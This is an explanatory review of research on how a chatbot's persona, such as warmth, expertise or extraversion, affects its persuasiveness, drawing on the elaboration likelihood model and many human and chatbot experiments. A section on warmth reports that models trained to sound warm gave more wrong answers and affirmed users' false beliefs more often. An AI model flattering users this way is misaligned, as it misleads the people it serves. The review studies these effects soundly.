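Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, come closest to testing b5 across many studies. They pooled 53 datasets, with about 4,500 participants, from experiments that attributed the same message to a credible or a non-credible source and measured attitudes at least twice afterwards. On average, the credible source had an advantage of 0.35 standard deviations immediately after the message and 0.21 at the later measurement, typically about two weeks later.

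They separated topics on which people probably already had an attitude, such as gun control, from topics on which people probably had none, such as a fictitious product or peace talks between two unfamiliar countries. They also estimated how much people knew about each subject. Someone can know a lot about mobile phones without having an attitude to a new brand.

| Prior attitude? | Knowledge of the subject | Advantage of credible source, immediately | Advantage later |
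|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low or moderate | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No | High | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Yes | Low or moderate | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Yes | High | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The elaboration likelihood model does well among people without a prior attitude. Credibility had much more influence on those who knew little and so were less able to evaluate the arguments. Credibility also had some effect on people with a prior attitude, but this effect did not clearly depend on their ability to think about the message, since the difference between the effects (0.33 and 0.24) was not statistically significant.

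The results for personal relevance are worse for the theory. In the 1981 examination experiment, the expert source had more influence when relevance was low. Kumkale and colleagues found no such pattern among people with prior attitudes. For them, the advantage of a credible source was 0.31 on topics of low relevance and 0.33 on topics of high relevance. Among people without prior attitudes, only two datasets involved a highly relevant topic, which is too few to judge whether relevance matters for them.

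In 1993, Hamilton, Hunter and Boster claimed that peripheral processes operate only when people form a new attitude, and Petty and his colleagues replied that prior attitudes should make no difference. Kumkale and colleagues conclude from these findings that credibility can influence people who already have a view, but less than it influences people who are forming one. Whether people who already have a view are able or motivated to think seems to matter little.

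The null results call for some caution. Kumkale and colleagues compared different studies, which varied in many ways besides relevance and knowledge. Two coders had to estimate relevance and knowledge, and they agreed less about these than about whether people had a prior attitude. No study of existing attitudes used a topic on which people knew almost nothing, so the bottom half of the table covers a narrower range of knowledge than the top half, which would make a real difference harder to find.

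The meta-analysis also covers only part of what a persona does. Kumkale and colleagues left out experiments that varied only the speaker's physical attractiveness, so their figures measure the effect of credibility, not charm. Few of the experiments varied argument strength, which may matter because the expert in the 1981 experiment had a clear advantage only when the arguments were weak. The figures also compare a credible source with a non-credible one, so some of the gap may come from people distrusting the non-credible source. Most chatbot experiments instead compare an appealing persona with a neutral or different one.

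Subject to those limits, an expert persona should make a chatbot slightly more persuasive about taxes, since people usually already have a view on them. The effect may be about as large for attentive users as for inattentive ones. The same persona should help more when the chatbot introduces an unfamiliar medical device, especially to someone who knows little about medicine.

The advantage of a credible source was largest among people with neither a prior attitude nor much knowledge, and it also faded fastest among them, from 0.75 to 0.35. The effect of a message with no source fell by only 0.07. This supports the claim that attitudes based on a cue are less durable than attitudes based on arguments.

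A more recent experiment on websites found less sign of the trade-off. In *The danger of not being typical*, people judged a bank from webpages that looked more or less typical and carried strong or weak messages. Some participants also did a working-memory task intended to limit their thinking. Strong messages improved ratings of the bank as an employer by 0.64 points, and a typical-looking page improved them by 0.53. Neither effect depended significantly on the memory task. For people's general attitude to the bank, there was an interaction between the page's look, the message and the memory task, but it only just reached significance (p = .048).

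### Is the reasoning circular?

Researchers pick strong arguments by checking which ones produce favourable thoughts in a test group. Critics object that this guarantees the theory's main result, that people who think carefully about strong arguments are persuaded by them. In *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, Areni complains that researchers have treated argument quality as "an expedient methodological tool" and have not developed it into a meaningful concept.

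Petty and Cacioppo largely accepted that description in 1986. They said that defining argument quality empirically postponed the question of what makes an argument persuasive. For their experiments, they needed two messages that careful readers would react to differently. They could then give both messages to new groups and judge how carefully each group was reading by how much its reactions to the two differed.

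This is a good answer to the critics' usual charge. Pretesting makes careful readers likely to prefer the strong message, but it doesn't guarantee that careless readers will respond less to the difference between strong and weak messages. The prediction failed in Many Labs 3, so it can't be true by definition. Students in that study preferred the strong arguments overall, but those who enjoyed thinking did not prefer them by a wider margin.

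The criticism is stronger when researchers infer that people thought carefully because argument quality had a large effect, and then use that careful thought to explain the effect. Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by setting the level of elaboration in advance, as in the 1981 experiment.

Even so, the empirical definition can group together arguments that differ in important ways. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* separates an argument's strength from its valence. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, explain that valence is how desirable a consequence is, and strength is how probable it is. For example, one argument for an exam might be that it will almost certainly make students' notes tidier, which few people care about, and another that it has a small chance of doubling their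 starting salaries. Pretest participants could rate both arguments as weak, the first because of its valence and the second because of its strength. If the "strong" messages in an experiment mostly describe more desirable outcomes, the results may show that careful readers notice attractive outcomes, but reveal little about whether they notice poor evidence.

Argumentation scholars have proposed checking the messages against criteria that do not depend on anyone's reactions. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) applies a method that assigns each type of argument its own critical questions. For example, one question for an argument that infers a cause from its usual effect is whether the effect really occurred. Researchers could use such criteria to judge an argument bad before finding out whether people liked it.

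Political topics make pretests especially hard to interpret. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment on eight political topics in which people could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their agreement with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. A chatbot's arguments might therefore count as strong in a pretest only because the test group already agreed with them.

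### What two rival theories predict about a speaker's appeal

Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model and the elaboration likelihood model make the same predictions for most experiments. Their predictions differ most clearly for careful users who hear good, clear arguments from an appealing persona. The heuristic-systematic model allows heuristic and systematic processing to happen together, so the persona can add to the effect of the arguments, as the trusted source did in Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment. Under the elaboration likelihood model, the persona's influence as a cue should shrink, perhaps to nothing, when users think this carefully.

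The heuristic-systematic model could also explain the findings about prior attitudes. If people think only until they are confident enough, an existing attitude may give them that confidence at once, whatever their ability or motivation. Kumkale and colleagues point out that this should not hold for people who distrust their own attitudes. A chatbot's claimed expertise might therefore have more influence on a user who is unsure of their opinion about a vaccine.

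Chaiken's model is also more specific about how likability persuades. People must apply a rule, such as "I usually agree with people I like", an example from *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion*. If an experimenter first reminded users that companies design chatbots to be likable, the rule should seem less reliable and a friendly persona should persuade them less. The elaboration likelihood model also allows pleasant feelings to transfer to the message without any rule, and in that case the reminder might make less difference.

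Kruglanski and Thompson's unimodel departs further from the elaboration likelihood model. It treats a speaker's traits as evidence like any other, so a job title would influence inattentive people only because it is short. Simply Psychology describes their contrasting example of an expert's résumé several pages long, which takes effort to evaluate and so should influence only people who are thinking hard. Kruglanski and Thompson also argue that the difference between cues and arguments tends to disappear when experimenters make them equally relevant.

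Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model reply that a patient facing surgery who studies a surgeon's career closely is treating it as an argument, so the résumé case also fits their theory. A better test compares a short cue with an equally short argument, because the theories' usual predictions differ in that case.

| Theory | Chatbot gives a one-line job title | Chatbot gives a strong argument in one easy sentence |
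|---|---|---|
| Elaboration likelihood model | Mainly influences inattentive users | Mainly influences careful users |
| Heuristic-systematic model | Influences inattentive users, and can add to good arguments for careful ones | Mainly influences careful users |
| Unimodel | Influences inattentive users because it is easy to use | Influences inattentive users too, if it seems equally relevant |

### Which predictions can chatbot researchers rely on?

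The best-supported prediction is that argument quality matters more when people think harder, at least when experimenters control how much they think. Measuring need for cognition is a much less dependable way to identify who is thinking hard, and its effects are likely to be small. Tests also give reasonable support to the prediction that a credible speaker most influences people who know little about the topic, and that this influence fades.

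The evidence that thinking harder weakens a speaker's influence is weak when people already have an opinion, as they do on most political issues. It is weaker still for the influence of warmth and charm, where it comes from single experiments such as Chaiken's from 1980. If a chatbot's persona swayed careful and careless users equally in a conversation about immigration, that would count against the claim, but research on human speakers had already given reason to doubt it in such a case.

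## When a model's persona changes, what else changes?

In the 1981 examination experiment, the researchers could change the source without changing the recording. Changing a chatbot's persona can also change its message, because the chatbot generates the message from a prompt that includes the persona. A warm version and a neutral version may give different reasons, state different facts or concede different points. If the warm version persuades more people, the cause could be its manner, its arguments or both.

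The earlier regression shows how misleading this can be. Let A, the strength of the arguments, also range from 0 to 1, and suppose that adding the persona changes A by d. An experimenter who compares the two chatbots would then measure a persona effect of b2 + b1d among people who think little, and (b2 + b5) + (b1 + b4)d among people who think hard. With the same invented numbers as before (b1 = 1, b2 = 4, b4 = 9, b5 = −4), these effects are 4 + d and 10d, respectively.

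| What the persona does | Low elaboration | High elaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as a cue, same arguments (d = 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Acts as a cue, better arguments (d = 0.4) | 4.4 | 4 |
| Acts as a cue, worse arguments (d = −0.4) | 3.6 | −4 |
| Has no appeal (b2 = b5 = 0), better arguments (d = 0.4) | 0.4 | 4 |

If the persona also improves the arguments, it seems to sway careful and careless people almost equally. A researcher might conclude that the elaboration likelihood model had failed, even though the cue works as it predicts. The better arguments inflate the persona's apparent effect ten times more among careful people, because in this example they respond ten times more to arguments.

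### Other traits and abilities

Researchers often describe a chatbot's personality using the Big Five, a standard set of traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Changing one of these in a language model tends to change the others. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between openness and extraversion was 0.94, compared with 0.43 in people. An "extraverted" chatbot might therefore persuade people because it also seems curious.

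The traits may be easier to separate inside the model. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found roughly independent directions for the five traits in the activations of one of Meta's Llama models. But steering along those directions was unreliable because other text in the prompt could easily override it.

Prompts also work better for some traits than for others. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompts clearly raised openness and neuroticism in a model's dialogue but had less effect on conscientiousness and agreeableness. If an "agreeable" chatbot persuades people no better than a neutral one, it may not have sounded very agreeable. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) also warns that small changes to a personality prompt can cause large swings in performance,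 so an experiment should use several versions of each prompt.

Li and colleagues tested how the personalities in BIG5-CHAT affected reasoning. The table shows a Llama 3 model's average scores on two sets of maths problems. The model scored 59.8 without a personality.

| Method | High extraversion | Low extraversion | High neuroticism | Low neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 56.6 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 61.8 |
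| Training on example replies | 64.2 | 64.7 | 59.4 | 65.3 |
| Training on preferred and rejected replies | 59.7 | 62.7 | 22.1 | 62.5 |

A neurotic persona might make the model worse at maths, or the model might be portraying somebody who makes mistakes. Either way, the user gets a wrong answer. The introverted prompt lowered the model's score by 26 points, while training on introverted replies didn't lower it at all. An experiment that prompts for extroversion and introversion, as Eder and colleagues' did, could therefore end up comparing a chatbot that handles figures well with one that handles them badly. Their model, GPT-5, is much stronger, so the gap may be far smaller in their experiment.

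Training on example replies raised the maths score for both the extroverted and the introverted model, which suggests that the training had effects unrelated to personality. Comparing two trained models with each other is therefore safer than comparing either with the original.

### Warmth and accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to change only a model's manner. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their exact meaning and factual accuracy. They checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals. Then they trained five models on the warm replies and asked them questions about medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

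The warm models made more mistakes on all four. The chance of a wrong answer rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above that average. The difference between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for example by suggesting London when asking for the capital of France. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm such beliefs, which researchers call sycophancy.

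Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the loss of accuracy. The warm models wrote shorter answers (734 characters on average, against 877), and shorter answers contained more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 points to 6.99. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone does not explain the loss. When the researchers asked for warmth in a system prompt instead, accuracy often fell too, but by less and not as consistently.

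These changes could make a warm chatbot more or less persuasive. It may give in to the user when its task is to correct a false belief, and so persuade less, but it may also defend a false claim more readily when that is its task. Either effect could cancel out or exaggerate the appeal of warmth itself. An experimenter who found no difference between a warm and a neutral chatbot would not know whether warmth had no appeal or worse arguments had offset it.

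It may be possible to train for warmth without such side effects. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) examined how much these effects depend on the training conversations. They built conversations in which the assistant stays warm while calming a disagreeable user. They found that ordinary warmth training also makes models easier to manipulate into producing harmful text. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that warm and original models refused harmful requests about equally often.

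### Personas that change the model's conclusions

A political persona can change what a model supports. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small models how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). Half the tweets used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear. The prompt told the model it was a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user.

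| Persona | Tweets without these techniques | Tweets with them |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.36 | 2.41 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 |

The two partisan personas gave similar ratings to the plain tweets but differed by a full point on the tweets that appealed to fear. On extracts from news articles, the gap was only about half a point (3.04 against 3.55). Antelmi and colleagues say that these ratings do not measure belief change. The ratings also don't show what the models would write. But a model that responds so differently to appeals to fear might well use them more in one persona than in the other. An experiment on partisan chatbots would then be testing the effect of rhetoric as well as political identity.

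Even when every persona gets the same evidence, a model that draws its own conclusion can reach a different one when its persona changes. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department in which seven AI agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. Each patient's reports were the same in every run, and only the prompts for the chair, who made the decision, and the chair's deputy changed. The chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs without a persona, 93% with an autocratic persona and 2% with an avoidant one. Nearly all decisions still included surgery at some point, so the persona mainly affected the timing.

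Those prompts contained rules of conduct, such as an instruction that the autocratic chair decide quickly, so the model was partly following instructions. When Bai and colleagues described only the chair's character, the autocratic persona kept 57% of its effect on immediate surgery and the avoidant persona kept 76%. The distinction between character and instructions also matters for persuasion, because a prompt to be confident and cite statistics specifies particular arguments as well as a personality.

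### How can researchers keep the arguments the same?

The cleanest method is to change only the label on a message, though this can't test the effect of tone. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) presented messages about four policy proposals as written by AI, as written by a human, or without a label, and found no significant difference in persuasion.

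To test tone, researchers can write a fixed list of arguments and have a model express each one in different styles. This is safer than letting a warm model answer freely, because its arguments could change along with its tone. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, GPT-4o rewrote existing replies, and the errors appeared when models trained on those rewrites answered new questions. But a fixed list only works until the user raises an objection it doesn't cover. The chatbot must then repeat itself or improvise, and if it improvises, the persona can affect the arguments again.

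Researchers can also compare the length and wording of the messages. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), language models' messages were longer, more complex and less hedged than people's. Hedging affects the claim as well as the style, since "this drug may help" claims less than "this drug helps". Adjusting for length in the analysis is only a partial solution, because the persona may have caused the difference in length. In a live conversation, length also depends on how much the user argues back.

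A third check is to have people rate the arguments without knowing which condition they came from. Beckmann, Link and Bachl did something similar in *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, where they asked 294 people in Germany to rate arguments for flu vaccination written by AI and by medical experts, without saying who had written them. A follow-up with 1,029 people tested whether naming the author changed the ratings. With personas, raters can still see that a message is warm even when the label is hidden, so researchers could have somebody reduce each conversation to a plain list of claims and ask the raters to judge that list.

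The neutral chatbot used for comparison needs checking too. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older models reply to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Nearly every reply expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like the one in the title, although the prompt had not asked for this. Trust was one of the rarest features of the human comments that had changed someone's mind. If a neutral chatbot already sounds this friendly, comparing it with a warm one may show little about the effect of warmth.

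### Can another model stand in for the listener?

Some researchers avoid the cost of recruiting people by having one model try to persuade another. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, did this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using 854 claims on political, ethical and social issues. They wrote the opening arguments in advance and varied only the gender or race in the persuader's persona, which was visible to the other model. They also had pairs of models discuss difficult science questions.

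On average across the models and both tasks, the most trusted persona changed the other model's answer 6.7 percentage points more often than the least trusted one, and personas varied by 4.7 points in how often they stuck to their own position. On the political and social claims, GPT-4o changed its stance in 78.7% of cases when the persuader was Asian and in 66.4% when the persuader was White. The models were also persuaded more often by personas from their own group. Gemini, for example, changed its stance 46.0% of the time when both personas had the same race, compared with 33.7% across all pairs.

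Because the opening arguments were fixed, these differences must come from the persona labels. The researchers found similar biases in conversations of up to five rounds, but there the persuaders wrote new arguments after the first round, so the content may have differed too.

Such results show how one model responds to another, but they can't show what a person would believe. The listener in these experiments starts with an opinion only because the prompt assigns it one, and its stated change of view is more text generated from that prompt. The answer format also affects the results. Gemini and DeepSeek rarely changed their stance in the first round, so for the single-round tests the researchers told the listener to state its position without giving reasons, which made it much easier to persuade. Telling a model that an issue affects it personally or that it is distracted also may not change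 how it processes an argument in the way that real motivation or distraction changes a person's thinking.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found that eight models were only slightly better than chance at predicting which replies had changed people's views. The test used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. In each pair, the original poster had credited one reply with changing their view and not the other. The models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest.

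Some posters may have ignored a good reply or never read it, and these flaws in the human record would lower any model's score. But they don't easily explain why people and models responded to different things. Replies that introduced new content were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade models. Assertive wording helped persuade people but had no detectable effect on models. Chen and colleagues also found that models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A test on simulated listeners could therefore overstate the benefit of an expert persona and understate that of an emotional or confident one.

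Giving the simulated listener a detailed background does not reliably make its answers more accurate. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small models the age, education, religion and other characteristics of real Americans, then compared the models' answers to 31 survey questions with those people's own. The added details brought no clear overall improvement and in many cases made the answers less accurate.

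### Has anyone run the full experiment?

No single published experiment with human participants appears to have randomly varied a chatbot's persona, the quality of its arguments and how much people think about those arguments. Petty and colleagues varied all three with human endorsers in their 1983 advertising experiment, so the design is well established.

In *The effect of chatbot anthropomorphic features and persuasion strategies*, Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 76 people to a charity chatbot that either had human-like features, such as a name, or did not, and that made either an emotional or a logical appeal. People found the personified chatbot more human-like but were no more willing to donate. With about 19 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It was also only a partial test of the elaboration likelihood model,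 because it compared emotional and logical appeals rather than strong and weak arguments, and did not vary how much people thought.

*Do Generative Chatbot Persuade Users?* (2026) applied the elaboration likelihood model to a survey of 438 experienced chatbot users. Those who found a chatbot more human-like reported more emotional trust in it, and this trust predicted how useful they found its information more strongly than trust in its competence did. But the survey did not randomly assign users to chatbots, so trusting a chatbot may have led people to see it as more human-like.

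*Investigating the persuasive potential of communicating with generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Kim and Wang, 2025) found that people thought more about mental health information when they used ChatGPT than when they used non-conversational online resources, because ChatGPT's replies seemed to respond to what they had said. This link was stronger among people who were more involved in the issue. The study did not vary persona, but a persona that makes a chatbot seem more responsive might also increase elaboration.

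## Does a chatbot's personality change people's opinions?

In the most direct test so far, an extroverted chatbot seemed warmer than an introverted one but changed people's opinions by the same amount. Eder and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 1,000 UK adults to each chat with GPT-5 about one of five public issues: higher taxes on the rich, space exploration, animal research, quotas for women in leadership, or limits on free speech to prevent hate speech. The researchers randomly chose the chatbot's personality and which side it argued.

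Participants rated four statements about their topic before and after the chat. Their opinion score was the average of the four ratings, from −2 to 2. People could leave the chat after three minutes, and it ended automatically after five. They then rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 5.

| Outcome | Extroverted chatbot | Introverted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 3.42 | 3.03 |
| Satisfaction | 3.60 | 3.37 |
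| Competence | 3.90 | 3.82 |
| Trust | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Perceived persuasiveness | 3.63 | 3.58 |
| Opinion change towards the chatbot's side | 0.198 | 0.200 |

The difference in warmth is clear. The difference in satisfaction probably is too, although Eder and colleagues call it non-significant in their text and highly significant in their regression table. The other differences are small enough to be due to chance.

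### How small an effect could the experiment detect?

Eder and colleagues designed their study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Among people who started with the same opinion and met a chatbot on the same side, opinions afterwards had a standard deviation of about 0.62 points. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is therefore about 0.12 points, more than half the average shift of 0.2 points.

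The result is a little more informative than the plan. With about 500 people per personality, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.08 to 0.08 points, so extroversion could still have made the chatbot up to about 40% more or less persuasive.

The experiment by Eder and colleagues rules out an effect as large as the one Kumkale and colleagues found for credible sources, which was 0.24 to 0.33 standard deviations among people with prior attitudes. Opinions in the experiment had an overall standard deviation of about 1 point, so an effect of that size would have been about 0.24 to 0.33 points, and Eder and colleagues would almost certainly have detected it.

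The two chatbots may have differed in more than personality. The prompts changed extroversion as intended. The extroverted version scored 5.00 out of 5 for extroversion on a questionnaire and the introverted one scored 1.27, and GPT-5 identified the intended personality in 47 of 50 simulated conversations. But the extroverted version also scored higher on agreeableness, conscientiousness and open-mindedness, and its conversations ran slightly longer (6.25 turns against 5.68). Nobody rated the arguments, so slightly worse arguments could have offset a more appealing manner. Eder and colleagues didn't ask participants how extroverted the chatbot seemed, although the warmth ratings suggest that people noticed some difference.

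### Does it help if the chatbot resembles the user?

Psychologists have long found that people tend to like others who resemble them, a pattern called the similarity-attraction effect. If people are more easily persuaded by those they like, an introverted chatbot should persuade introverts more than extraverts.

Eder and colleagues found the opposite for liking. Introverts rated the introverted chatbot as less warm, competent and trustworthy than extroverts did, while both groups rated the extroverted chatbot about the same. They suggest that two reserved partners may find it hard to keep a conversation going, or that people are used to outgoing chatbots. Matching the chatbot's personality to the user's had no detectable effect on how far opinions moved.

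Sharing an opinion mattered much more. People rated a chatbot that agreed with them as warmer, more competent, more trustworthy and more persuasive.

A chatbot can also resemble its user in political identity. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot about an issue they had chosen, in a study reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026). The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of either the participant's party or the other one, and whether it agreed with the participant was varied separately. If people trust their own side, disagreement from a supporter of their own party should be especially persuasive.

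Participants' own views did not shift meaningfully in any condition, though they did respond to the party label. For example, people who talked to an agreeing chatbot from the other party felt about 4 points warmer towards the other party than people who talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party. Because participants had chosen issues that mattered to them, they may have been hard to persuade whoever was speaking. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether a shared party label would make a chatbot more persuasive on an issue people care less about.

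### Did people move more towards chatbots that disagreed with them?

In Eder and colleagues' experiment, people found agreeing chatbots more persuasive but seemed to move further after talking to disagreeing ones. The table gives the predictions of their regressions for someone who starts one point from the middle of the opinion scale. (One of the confidence intervals they print for opinion change does not contain its own estimate, so the regression coefficients are a better guide.)

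| Person's first opinion | Chatbot argues | Perceived persuasiveness | Shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour (+1) | For | 3.9 | 0.00 |
| In favour (+1) | Against | 3.4 | 0.32 |
| Against (−1) | Against | 3.9 | 0.11 |
| Against (−1) | For | 3.3 | 0.38 |

Users who already agreed had probably heard the arguments before and had little reason to move. This seems more likely than a ceiling effect, meaning that they had no room on the scale to agree more. Eder and colleagues think a ceiling effect is unlikely to be the main reason, because only 3% of participants had reached the end of the scale. The table supports this, since someone at +1 has a whole point left, five times the average shift. That person might already have given the most extreme answer to a few of the four statements, but this would hardly explain a shift of zero.

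Regression to the mean is a more serious rival explanation. Some people's first answers will have been more extreme than their usual view, and these people would tend to give milder answers the second time even if they had not talked to the chatbot. This shift looks like persuasion when the chatbot disagrees with them and like resistance when it agrees.

Disagreement may not have made the chatbots any more effective. If people who start one point from the middle would drift back by 0.15 points without any conversation, and every chatbot then moves everyone 0.20 points towards its own side, people would seem to move 0.35 points towards a disagreeing chatbot and 0.05 towards an agreeing one. These are the averages in the table.

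The chatbots persuaded people. Among those who started at +1, people who talked to a chatbot arguing against the proposal ended 0.32 points below those whose chatbot argued for it. Random assignment makes that comparison fair, but the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from disagreeing chatbots changing minds and how much from agreeing chatbots keeping people from drifting. The experiment needed a control group who answered the questions twice without chatting to separate the two effects.

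Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, in which people used a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion. They report that a chatbot that consistently opposed people made them significantly more likely to change their opinion than the other types did, although people trusted it less. The study had only 83 participants in three groups, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

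### Can ratings of persuasiveness stand in for belief change?

Even with the uncertainty about drift, the ratings are a poor measure of how much each chatbot changed people's opinions. Eder and colleagues asked whether the chatbot was "persuasive", "convincing" and argued "compellingly", and people tend to think well of arguments for what they already believe. If every chatbot moved people equally, the ratings would still be half a point higher for chatbots that agreed with the user.

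The main evidence in favour of such ratings is a meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. It found a correlation of 0.41, across 40 results, between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, and concluded that the ratings are useful for testing campaign messages.

But a correlation like this can appear even when the ratings don't indicate who changed their mind. In the last table, a supporter and an opponent of the proposal both met a chatbot arguing for it. The supporter rated the chatbot 3.9 and ended with an attitude of about 1.0, while the opponent rated it 3.3 and ended at about −0.6. The supporter gave the higher rating and had the more favourable final attitude, but only the opponent's attitude changed.

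A correlation between people's ratings of a chatbot and how much their opinions change also can't show which of two chatbots persuades more. Suppose everyone gives a funny chatbot an extra point for its jokes, but the jokes persuade nobody. Among the people who talk to either chatbot, those who give higher ratings might still change their opinions more. But a developer who picked the chatbot with the higher average rating would be picking the funnier one, not necessarily the more persuasive one.

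In other chatbot experiments, people's impressions of a chatbot have not matched its effect on them. Genç and colleagues' pessimistic charity chatbots seemed less trustworthy, but people tended to donate more to them. In *Sensed but Not Told*, an experiment with 24 people, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot live readings of the user's heart rate and pupil size in some conversations. After the second of four conversations, they told participants that the chatbot had these readings. Participants then rated it as less persuasive, but their opinions moved about as much as before. However, the disclosure always came at the same point, so the ratings may have fallen because participants were getting bored.

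Ratings of persuasiveness and measured belief change sometimes agree. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warning also lowered ratings of ChatGPT's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations.

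Ratings of persuasiveness are worth collecting because they record what people thought of the chatbot, but an experiment that reports only ratings can't show whether the persona changed anyone's mind.

### Personality and the credibility of search answers

Ratings of credibility have a similar limitation. In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) showed 190 people screenshots of a chatbot recommending sights in Iceland, giving a recipe for garlic lemon spaghetti and summarising the plot of the film *Song of the Sea*. They had GPT-4 rewrite the answers to express a high or low level of one Big Five trait without changing the facts. Each person saw three answers, each to a different question, with one high in a single trait, one low in it and one unaltered. Participants rated how believable, accurate, trustworthy, unbiased and complete the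 information was.

| Trait | Credibility when high (1–7) | Credibility when low (1–7) | Effect size (r, from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 | 0.87 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 | 0.63 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 | 0.40 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 | 0.41 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 | 0.15 |

These differences are much bigger than those Eder and colleagues found in trust and competence. The largest is the easiest to explain without personality. The conscientious answers averaged 208 words and the unconscientious ones 141, and the extra words added information. For example, the conscientious recipe gave exact measurements, timings and alternative ingredients, while the other told the reader to chop "a few cloves" of garlic. A careful reader has good reason to call the conscientious one more complete. In the elaboration likelihood model's terms, much of this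 personality effect probably comes from arguments.

Extraversion lowered credibility, although Byeon and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people may find a very sociable chatbot less reliable. The evidence is fairly weak, since the difference had a p value of 0.031, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five traits. When the researchers instead used how extraverted participants found each chatbot, the link was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The evidence for neuroticism was stronger in that analysis (p < 0.001), perhaps because the neurotic chatbot's answers expressed worry about each step and repeatedly included "okay?".

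Even a large effect on credibility does not show that beliefs changed. Participants probably had no opinion about the spaghetti to change, and Byeon and colleagues did not ask them whether they would follow the recipe or believed the plot summary. A reader might rate a sloppy summary as less credible and still believe it, because there is no reason to doubt it. People can also respect a source without being persuaded by it, as students did in the 1981 examination experiment when the exam was only a year away.

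### A second chatbot that changes its mind

A social cue did affect attitudes in an experiment where people watched another AI agent being persuaded. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) recruited 480 people in Japan, in four groups of 120, for a text chat about healthy eating. One agent argued for regular or balanced meals over five turns. In three of the groups, a second agent called Yuu joined the participant's side of the conversation. Yuu raised doubts at first, then either accepted the advice in the third turn or stayed unconvinced. In some groups, the participant first had a friendly five-turn chat with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning.

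The table shows how much higher each group scored than the group in which a friendly Yuu stayed unconvinced. Both outcomes use five-point scales.

| Group | Attitude change | Perceived persuasiveness of the arguing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Yuu persuaded, after a friendly chat | 0.625 | 0.367 |
| Yuu persuaded, no friendly chat | 0.200 (not significant) | 0.400 |
| No second agent | 0.358 | Not significant |

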